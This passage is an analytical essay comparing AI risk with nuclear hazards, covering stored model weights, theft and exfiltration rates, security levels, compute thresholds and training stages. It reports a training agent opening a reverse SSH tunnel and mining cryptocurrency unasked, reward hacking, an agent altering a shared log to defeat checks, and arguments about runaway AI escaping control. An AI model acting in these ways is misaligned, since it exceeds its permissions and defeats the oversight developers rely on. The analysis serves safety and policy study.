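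Some engineers would object to asking whether a model is dangerous by itself. In system safety, a field that the engineer Nancy Leveson did much to shape, safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and rules. A system can fail even when every component works as designed, because accidents often come from how the parts interact.

Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post written after a workshop on Leveson's methods, applies this to AI with an example that suits stored weights well. Snover argues that it makes no sense to ask whether a hard disk is safe, because that depends on what people build with it. A disk that holds a hospital's only copy of its patient records is part of an unsafe system, but the same disk could be part of a safe one if the hospital kept copies in several places. He also imagines a superintelligent model that can output only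 "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", so the system around it limits what it can do, however clever it is.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a similar argument about misuse. An email that tricks someone into clicking a link can look like ordinary marketing, because the malicious part is the web page behind the link. The model that writes the email has no access to that page, so it could reliably refuse such requests only by refusing to write emails. Filters that scan emails and block dangerous websites are a better defence. They say the argument applies less strongly to accidents, which matter most for the comparison with reactors.

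A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of these points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe two traditions that reflect this disagreement. Traditional engineers assess "downstream" safety in a particular setting, such as the roads and weather in which a self-driving car will operate. Work on the most advanced AI models is mostly about "upstream" safety, which includes whether a model, whatever its eventual use, can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

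Snover is right about hard disks, but his general claim that components cannot be safe or unsafe is too broad. The caesium capsule in Goiânia was a component of a treatment machine. Locks, guards and records affected the risk it posed but not its capacity for harm. Engineers therefore need to know both what harm a component could do and how well the rest of the system controls it. The U.S. Department of Energy separates these questions by ranking nuclear facilities without giving credit for their safeguards.

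The system view also gives no reason to exempt AI companies, because an internal deployment is itself a system made up of a model, its tools and permissions, the company's network and the staff who supervise it. A model that can only choose between two labels is safe almost anywhere, but one that can write and run programs can do whatever its account permits and whatever flaws in the company's security allow. The system view therefore supports inspecting the company as well as its products.

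### From an action to a chance to stop it

A further action helps outsiders only if someone can stop it in time. That person has to notice the action and respond before the harm becomes irreversible:

time to notice + time to respond < time until irreversible harm

CrowdStrike's faulty update failed this test because the company withdrew it only after it had crashed millions of computers. An employee could have stopped the update beforehand, but nobody knew they needed to.

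Narayanan and Kapoor's long causal chain is reassuring because it offers many such opportunities. If people have a probability p of catching a harmful action at each of n steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets past all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If people catch four out of five harmful actions at each step, 1 in 5 gets past a single step, but only about 1 in 3,000 gets past five steps if the checks fail independently. If all five checks rely on the same activity log and an agent can alter it, they may work no better than one. Similarly, an explosion at a nuclear facility can break up the material and destroy the containment at the same time.

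An agent inside a company may have to get past far fewer steps than a new product does, because nobody needs to turn it into a product, sell it or persuade an industry to change its habits. Kapoor and Narayanan accept something similar about deliberate misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They rely instead on defenders being better prepared. An agent that decided on a harmful action itself could also skip that process.

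If the agent takes the action, it may also do so without any person deciding that it should. A customer who asks a model for help with a crime has to choose to ask, and the law or their conscience may deter them. When an agent finds a harmful way to complete a legitimate task, the last human decision may have been to assign the task hours earlier. The joint statement in Asterisk accepts that training cannot yet reliably prevent this. Both groups expect AI systems to remain misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' or users' intentions, often in ways that evaluations miss.

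They disagree about whether outside controls can make up for that. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide says that controlling AI without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control without alignment is enough. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team accepts that outside controls can work for weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They therefore disagree mainly about how capable a system can become before people can no longer contain it.

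Automatic systems may be able to stop harm that unfolds too fast for people to respond. Reactors already have such systems, and the one at Three Mile Island shut itself down before its operators understood what was wrong. An AI company could likewise automatically cut off any agent that contacts an unfamiliar computer. But an automatic cutoff works only if it can detect harmful actions. This is easier in a reactor, where temperature and pressure have known safe ranges, than with an AI agent, where the same command may be routine maintenance in one task and sabotage in another. This dependence on context limits what an automatic monitor can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in arguing that models cannot prevent misuse.

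When the action happens inside the company, outsiders have even less chance to stop it. People can refuse to buy an unsafe product, and a regulator can ban it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the self-driving car company Cruise, which took more risks than its competitor Waymo and fell behind after losing its licence. Outside pressure worked there because Cruise's cars were on public roads. Kwon and Casper found that AI rules also focus mostly on external use. A hospital that an internal agent might disrupt has no contract to cancel and may not know the agent exists.

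In this respect, the hospital is in much the same position as a reactor's neighbours, because only the operator has opportunities to intervene. As a partial remedy, the joint statement proposes that independent auditors assess AI systems during training as well as afterwards.

### Power, access and permission

Supporters of the use-only answer can reply that even a running AI system depends on things people provide. It needs electricity, computer chips, passwords, network connections and permission to use tools, and people can refuse or withdraw any of these.

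This reply describes a real advantage of AI systems over reactors. An AI system has nothing like a reactor's decay heat, which nobody can turn off. It stops if staff cut the power to every computer it runs on. Staff can also quickly reduce what it is able to do. A company can cancel an agent's access to a database in minutes, whereas Sellafield has spent decades trying to empty its waste tanks. Kletz advised chemical engineers that what you don't have can't leak, and that advice is much easier to apply to an AI system's permissions than to fission products.

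However, stopping the system does not undo what it has already done. A deleted database may be recoverable from a backup, but nobody can take back a published secret. A program that copies itself, as NotPetya did, can keep spreading after its source goes offline, and so could an agent that had started a copy of itself on someone else's computer. Cutting the power stops the system only if staff know everywhere it is running.

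People also have strong reasons to grant permissions in advance, because an agent would lose much of its value if someone had to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such approval tends to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to faster but less safe arrangements. They call letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation", though they expect the resulting safety problems to discourage companies from going too far. The joint statement in November 2025 still assumed that AI would be unable to work autonomously for long periods until it roughly matched the best humans in all areas. Six months later, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about mounting evidence that agents could already do so on some tasks.

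Internal use also gives us less reason to expect that a system will prove itself on minor tasks first. Developers do much of their testing in the weeks before release, so their staff work with a new model when they know least about how it behaves. A company can still start the model on minor tasks in an isolated network. But if its engineers want help with important code immediately, the newest model may get valuable access before it has much of a record.

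These points don't refute the reply, but they do mean that permissions protect outsiders only if the company manages them well. A developer could, for example, make its agents' access expire every few hours unless an employee renewed it. If the staff left and the agents could not renew the access themselves, the agents would soon be unable to affect anything outside their own computers and would come close to passing the walk-away test.

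## Stored model weights as a hazard

The main reason to treat stored model weights as dangerous in themselves is that they can be stolen. Permissions limit what a model can do on its developer's computers, but a thief can run the weights elsewhere without those limits.

The research group METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even while the developer keeps it private. METR was objecting to AI developers' safety policies, which mostly concentrated on tests before public release. Those policies followed the pattern of crash tests for cars and clinical trials for drugs, which companies run before sale because the main danger is to the customer. With a private AI model, employees might misuse it, or agents might pursue goals that nobody gave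 them. The developer can prevent both by not running the model, but someone could still steal it.

According to METR, a company can withdraw a public model to end misuse by customers, or stop using a model internally to end the risks of that use. But stopping a training run doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights already produced can still be stolen. METR concluded that even storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable threat, and it urged developers to secure their existing weights before building more powerful models.

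Stored weights therefore fit the definition of a stored hazard closely. But an AI developer can delete the file, which removes the hazard within hours if nobody else has a copy. A reactor operator cannot do the same with caesium, which takes decades to decay. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is unlikely to delete the weights, and deletion would not remove the hazard if someone had already stolen a copy.

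### What a thief still needs

To do harm with stolen weights, a thief needs several things besides the file:

- Computing hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which fit in a single server, have about 1.1 terabytes of memory between them, just enough to load it. A company or a rich criminal group could buy or rent such a server, but it would do far less work than a developer's data centre.
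- Skill. Someone has to know how the numbers fit together, get software to run them efficiently, and build the scaffolding that turns a model into an agent.
- A purpose. A rival company might only want to save the cost of training its own model, which would hurt the developer but not the public.
- A target. Hackers need computers with flaws they can exploit, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory and materials.

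Criminals and spies can also misuse a model without stealing it. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, cites Anthropic's statement that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. Because those hackers were using Anthropic's computers, the company could watch for misuse and close accounts, which it cannot do with a stolen copy. A thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, or steal one of the helpful-only versions that companies often run internally.

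The chance of a catastrophe from theft is the product of several chances. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in a given year there is a 10% chance that someone steals the weights. If they do, there is an 80% chance that the thief can run the model, a 5% chance that the thief wants to cause mass harm, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The result is

0.10 × 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0002

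or 1 in 5,000 a year. Nobody knows the real figures, and they probably depend on one another. Intelligence agencies are among the groups best able to steal weights, but they seldom want indiscriminate destruction. Groups that do want it are usually much worse at hacking. This favours the use-only answer.

However, the person who steals the weights may not be the one who uses them, just as the men who took the caesium capsule in Goiânia sold it to a dealer. If a thief put the weights on the internet, somebody who wanted to cause mass harm would almost certainly get them. If that chance rises from 5% to 100% in the example and nothing else changes, a catastrophe becomes 20 times as likely, or 1 in 250 a year.

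### Weights compared with a radioactive stock

| Property | Radioactive stock | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| If left alone | May give off enough heat to drive its own release | Do nothing |
| Copying | Impossible | Exact copies cost almost nothing |
| Release of a small part | Does a roughly proportionate amount of harm | Is almost useless to a thief |
| Spread | Dilutes the material | Leaves every copy as capable as the original |
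| Detection | Instruments can pick up tiny amounts far away | The original stays in place, so the owner may notice nothing |
| Recovery | People can remove soil and restrict food | Nobody can be sure of finding every copy |
| Direct effect on people | Radiation can injure anyone exposed | None until someone runs the model |
| Change over time | Decays at a fixed rate | Matter less as other models catch up |

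The equation for a nuclear release doesn't apply to model weights, because a reactor cannot release more caesium than it holds, while people can make a thousand copies of one stolen file. In this respect weights are more like the virus at Pirbright, where a tiny leak could start an outbreak of any size, although an idle file doesn't copy itself as a virus does.

Barriers also work differently for model weights than for radioactive material. A filter that stops 99.9% of the caesium reduces the release a thousandfold, whereas security that defeats 99.9% of attempted thefts makes a theft much less likely but doesn't reduce how much a successful thief gets, which is the whole model. In the nuclear industry's terms, better security for weights reduces the risk without reducing the hazard.

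Stolen weights lose value, probably much faster than caesium decays. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip lagged the most capable models by a year or less on several measures of general performance. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, someone who steals the best model gains about a year over someone who waits for a free download.

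But the theft matters less after a year only because anyone can by then get a similar model legally. Radioactive decay reduces the hazard by destroying the dangerous material, whereas open models that catch up with a stolen one spread the dangerous ability to far more people, and the developer's security no longer protects anyone from it. Keeping the weights secure therefore only postpones the danger unless defenders use the year to fix software flaws or improve screening for dangerous biological orders.

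### How quickly a thief could copy the file

The size of the file affects how hard it is to steal. If a model has n parameters, each stored in b bytes, and the connection carries r bits per second, the transfer takes

t = 8 × n × b / r

Transferring a trillion parameters at one byte each over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Halving the connection speed doubles the time.

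| Speed available to the thief | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months |

A developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, which gives staff time to notice a theft and cut the connection before the thief has a usable copy. A low enough limit can extend the time to react from two hours to three months. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits.

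A strict limit on outgoing data is harder to enforce when the product is popular. If 100 million people each receive 10,000 characters of text a day, the company sends out a terabyte a day, as much data as the weights contain. A thief who could hide pieces of the weights in 1% of that traffic would have the whole file in 100 days. The company would have to inspect the content of its outgoing data as well as measure the volume.

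Network limits also do not stop someone from carrying weights out on a portable drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. Weights are easier to steal from a laptop than from a guarded data centre. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that developers sometimes keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, although the speaker expects them to keep weights increasingly in data centres.

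### How well developers guard weights

A reactor containment has to withstand heat and pressure, which engineers can calculate. Security staff face people who look for the weakest point and change their methods when one fails. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues therefore defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should stop:

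1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who look for easy opportunities.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The routine operations of leading intelligence services and similar organisations.
5. The highest-priority operations of the world's most capable intelligence services.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarises a report that Irregular's chief executive co-wrote. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. A thief can bribe or threaten an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or exploit a software flaw, and a defence against one of these may be useless against the others.

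Developers' public claims don't correspond exactly to this scale, and the speaker in *Security* could offer only a personal estimate because the information was not public. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced security measures intended to stop criminal groups and most other attackers outside governments. It explicitly did not claim protection against states that target the company or against sophisticated insiders. The announced protection roughly matches the third level, except that it leaves out the hardest part of the insider problem.

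Level 5 is still largely a design goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn it into detailed requirements, appeared only in 2026. It describes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. A developer would have to meet the standard while its staff keep training and using models in the same data centres.

Two cases from October 2026 offer some evidence about the lower levels. In one, Cathedral, a months-old security startup, disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was testing under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. The agents exploited flaws in software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, personnel and IT work, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

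Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of business systems but said, as Chowdhary reports, that they never reached source code or weights. The company said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

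The companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the threat to national security and of not fully disclosing what it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have commercial reasons to favor their own accounts, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a major problem, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). He called the risk from connected outside software common, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

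If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its weights worked. But it was tested only against the methods Cathedral tried, and a patient attacker might have used the stolen messages to impersonate a colleague with better access.

The other case involved an insider. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company then installed a camera, which filmed an engineer checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and he faces a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Security footage had shown him about half a dozen times in September near the room, which he had no authority to use. OpenAI said it had no indication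 that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

Both incidents concerned know-how more than weights, because the agents reached messages about models and the device could only record conversations. Know-how may be harder to protect. A later RAND report points out that a company can keep its weights in one secure place, whereas its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. A rival that learns the methods can train its own model, so guarding the weights blocks only one way to get the same capability. Training a model is much slower than stealing one, however, and takes far more computing hardware.

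The evidence that nobody took weights comes from the two companies themselves. It is also weaker than similar evidence would be for a radioactive release, because no outside instrument can detect a copied file and a competent thief would leave few traces inside the company. The two cases involved a small startup and one employee, so they give little indication of how the companies would fare against a large country's intelligence service.

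### What could play the part of becquerels

The U.S. Department of Energy ranks its nuclear facilities by what they store. To rank AI companies the same way, a regulator would need a measure for model weights comparable to becquerels for radioactive material.

File size doesn't measure how hazardous a model's weights are. Before training, the parameters are random numbers, but the file is already as large as it will be afterwards. A terabyte of untrained weights is harmless, while a trained model of the same size might be able to find flaws in a bank's software. A reactor core full of fresh fuel also looks much like one that has run for two years, but instruments can distinguish them immediately.

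Lawmakers have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. Their unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. If every parameter takes part in processing each piece of text, the total for pretraining is approximately

C = 6 × n × D

where n is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words in the training text. Training uses about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A trillion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case n counts only those.

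The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This brings extra duties for the provider, including protecting the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, keeps that figure. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model trained with less computation because of its abilities or impact, and it can change the threshold.

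California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher, and counts later training as well as the original run. The imaginary trillion-parameter model falls between the two thresholds. The California law applies to developers that have trained a model above its threshold or begun to, so a company can't avoid it by keeping the model private. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they secure unreleased weights. The theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, and the file could already have spread widely by then.

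Training computation has practical advantages over other measures because a developer can estimate it before a run starts and an auditor can check it against records of chips and electricity. But it predicts danger much less reliably than becquerels do. A better training method or cleaner data can produce a more capable model from the same computation. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the computation.

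Computation doesn't add up as radioactivity does, either. The Department of Energy's rule adds the fractions, so two substances that each reach 60% of their thresholds put a facility over the limit. But two models trained on 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations each are both weaker than one trained on 1.2 × 10²⁵, and a thief who stole both might be no better off than with just one of them.

### Thresholds when AI gets cheaper

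A computing threshold can go out of date in a few years, whereas a threshold for caesium-137 needs little revision because a becquerel of it is as harmful today as it was in 1986. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. For most of that period, they tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, for example, answering 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

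A 13-fold yearly fall means that the cost halves about every three months, but this half-life is not fixed like that of a radioactive substance. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium before competition pushes prices down.

Other estimates differ, though all show a rapid fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier research in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about 3-fold on another. The rate depends on the test, and none of these tests measures the ability to cause mass harm.

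These figures measure the cost of using a finished model, which also depends on chip prices and profit margins, so they don't show that the computation needed for training has fallen 13-fold a year. If the training computation needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, matching a 2023 model that needed 10²⁵ operations would take 10²⁵ / 27, or about 4 × 10²³, in 2026. The law would presume that only the older model had high impact capabilities, even though the two were equally capable.

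The European threshold may also catch too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which was based on 2023 technology, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would spare ordinary models but miss more of the small, efficient ones, and lowering it would do the opposite, so no single figure would avoid both errors for long.

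Newer models do the same work more cheaply, but an old stolen model still needs as much arithmetic for each answer. Its running costs therefore fall only as fast as the price of computing, which Roodman and Bye found to be falling far more slowly than the cost of achieving a given benchmark score. The stolen model soon becomes poor value compared with newer ones, while people without stolen weights can do more with the same money.

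Regulators could use computation only to choose which models to examine, then test those models for specific abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. If developers tested models before widespread internal use, as METR proposes, some of this evidence would be available early enough to decide how well to guard the weights. Such tests come closer to measuring the hazard than computation does, much as a radiation dose is a better guide to injury than a count of becquerels. But the results depend on how well the testers use the model, and better scaffolding can reveal abilities that an earlier test missed.

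The danger of an ability also depends on the defences of its potential targets. A model that can exploit a flaw in Windows is much less dangerous once most organisations have fixed the flaw, so the hazard from a file of weights can fall without any change to the file. The hazard can also rise if people build better tools for the model or connect more of the economy to the kind of system it can attack.

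## What a training run holds while it is running

A stored file of weights can't affect anything until someone runs it, but during training the model is already running on thousands of chips, often for months. The stage of training determines whether something harmful could leave the building.

| Stage | What the computation does | What could leave the site |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicts text and adjusts the weights | Weights, if someone steals them |
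| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates recorded examples of good work | Weights, if someone steals them |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts tasks, often with tools, and adjusts the weights according to the scores | Weights, and anything the model sends over a network |

### Stages in which the model only predicts

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a predictor on a very large body of data. The training program uses each prediction to adjust the weights and then discards the prediction. A model in pretraining may assign a high probability to a command that would erase a database, but no computer runs it.

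Pretraining therefore does well on the walk-away test. If the staff left, the run would continue until it finished or the hardware failed, and the result would be a file. Developers save copies of the weights during the run so that a breakdown doesn't destroy all their progress, and a thief could take one of those copies before training ends. In nuclear terms, pretraining builds up a stock of hazard but doesn't supply anything that would release it.

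Researchers track how the stock grows with a measure called loss. If the model gives probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next, then

loss = average of −ln p

Lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

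Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An inspector who measured the stock of capability at the end of pretraining would therefore have missed a large part of it, which builds up during reinforcement learning, when the model can act.

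Supervised fine-tuning usually comes between the two. The model learns to imitate recorded examples, such as a programmer fixing a bug. It takes no outside action during this training, but developers increasingly get the examples by recording other AI agents that do take outside actions as they work.

### The stage in which it acts

In *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, a rollout is one attempt at a task during reinforcement learning. The model runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, repeating these steps until the attempt ends. Later rollouts use the model's weights as adjusted by training.

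The report cites earlier work in which rollouts, the model's attempts at tasks, often made up about 70% of the cost of this stage. Most of the cost therefore comes from the model acting, and less from updating its weights. The team's software can run tens of thousands of these attempts at once, each in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain whatever the agent does.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers a team was using to train ROME, an agent for programming and similar work. The traffic included probes of the internal network and what looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside hacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided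 with episodes in which the agent was using tools and executing code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the relevant steps itself.

In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel lets the outside computer send commands back into the network. The connection starts inside the network, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. The agent also used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency. No task included instructions to open a tunnel or mine cryptocurrency, and the agent did not need to do either to complete its tasks.

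The matching timestamps and logs are good evidence that the agent did these things, but weaker evidence of why. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, meaning a means to something else, but neither mining nor a tunnel has an obvious link to a better score on a programming task. The consequences were small. The team mentions wasted computing, higher costs, and legal and reputational exposure, but reports no harm to outsiders.

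Even so, the case shows that a model can act before its developer has finished training it. ROME was not especially capable. The finished model completed 24.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. The team's sandbox software can restrict outgoing connections, but the traffic got out, so the restrictions either had a gap or were not in place. The first warning came from the cloud provider's firewall rather than from anyone watching the training, and the behaviour recurred in later runs before the team traced it.

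### Very rare behaviour in a very large run

Reinforcement learning is harder to supervise than ordinary use by a few employees because it involves many more attempts. The ROME team trained on more than a million recorded attempts. If a model did something dangerous in 1 of every 100,000 attempts, a run of a million would contain about ten cases. A thousand tests of the same model beforehand would have a 99% chance of turning up none.

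The share can also change during the run, because training makes a dangerous shortcut more common if it earns a high score. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which presents software for this kind of training, reports that agents showed reward hacking and other bad behaviour during training, and that checking their attempts by hand was inconvenient. The software therefore includes a system that records the attempts.

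A recording helps only if a person or a program checks it in time. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's testing began. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

A reinforcement learning run falls between a disk and a reactor on the walk-away test. Each attempt ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit, but the software keeps starting new attempts, even unattended, until the run has used up its tasks or its budget. The worst result of most attempts is bad code. The possible harm depends on how capable the model is and what it can reach from the sandbox. A developer can run the whole stage on machines with no internet access, but must then leave out tasks that need the live web.

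### A stock and a chain reaction

Rollouts could release something from an AI company during training. Separately, the research could run out of control, with each AI system helping to build a better one. Writers often compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, which is a different danger from a stock of fission products.

Physicists describe a chain reaction with the multiplication factor k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If N₀ fissions start the process, then after n generations the number is

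N = N₀ × kⁿ

This is the formula for the spread of an infection, with k in place of R. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1.

| k | Change after 100 generations | Change after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Falls to 37% | Falls to 0.004% |
| 1 | None | None |
| 1.001 | Grows by 11% | Grows 2.7-fold |
| 1.01 | Grows 2.7-fold | Grows 21,000-fold |

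In a graphite reactor like Chernobyl's, a generation lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the last column covers roughly one second. No operator could control a process that fast. Reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fission appear late, from seconds to a minute afterward. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than that share, the late neutrons limit how fast the reaction can grow. At 1.001, the reaction then takes about a minute to grow 2.7-fold instead of a second, which gives operators and automatic systems time to respond. Above roughly 1.0065, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons. The margin is smaller in used fuel because plutonium gives off fewer of them.

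At Chernobyl, k went past that margin. In the reactor's design, graphite slowed neutrons and water absorbed them. As the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so k rose. The power then rose too, boiling more water. The surge lasted seconds and destroyed the core.

The surge broke the reactor's barriers, but almost all the radioactivity that spread across Europe had built up during earlier operation. Suppose, generously, that the reactor ran at 100 times full power for ten seconds. That would produce as many fissions as 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) of normal operation. The core had been running for more than two years, so the surge would have added less than 0.002% to its caesium-137 and about 0.1% to its iodine-131. The same surge in a core of fresh fuel could still have killed people in the building, but it would have barely contaminated farmland in Sweden and Austria.

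### Whether AI research resembles the surge

AI research that uses AI has the same kind of feedback as a chain reaction. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, describes a loop in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model. Davidson thinks the key question is whether this loop is strong enough to speed up even with a fixed amount of computing hardware.

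A simple model shows what depends on the answer. Suppose that a model's ability doubles in 12 months and that each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The doublings take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months and so on, and the total for any number of them stays below

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

No real process doubles forever, so the formula means only that growth would reach some other limit within five years. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last, the tenth alone takes more than five years. The comparison with k is weaker here, because a chain reaction with k below 1 dies out, whereas AI progress below its threshold slows but continues as people keep doing research. Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even without runaway growth.

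Unlike Chernobyl's surge, which added almost nothing to the stock, the feedback in AI research builds it, because each round leaves behind a more capable model. AI-driven research therefore grows like the surge but adds to the stock like ordinary reactor operation. The surge also blew the building open, whereas improving a model does not release its weights from the data centre. A release would still need theft, a rollout that gets out of its sandbox, or an agent at work inside the company.

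Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn of runaway AI improvement in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), using Chernobyl as one of their examples. They argue that reactors are hard to control because the reaction is fast, amplifies itself and leaves a narrow margin between working and exploding. They think AI shares these features and is worse in one respect, since reactor engineers understood the physics but nobody understands much of what happens inside a large neural network. They argue that an AI good at AI research would help build a better one, until improvements came faster than people could check them. Because training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend, the resulting system would pursue something else and be capable enough to defeat attempts to stop it.

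Narayanan and Kapoor answer such arguments by saying that the most important bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, in the money, access and real-world experience that other people control. They also doubt that more research effort translates directly into progress. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas.

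One bottleneck limits making a more capable model, and a separate one limits turning that capability into power over the outside world. The evidence from late 2026 is almost entirely about the first.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

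The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also near the maximum, which makes further progress hard to measure.

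According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep information from other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, which METR itself considers less than ideal.

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the work, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

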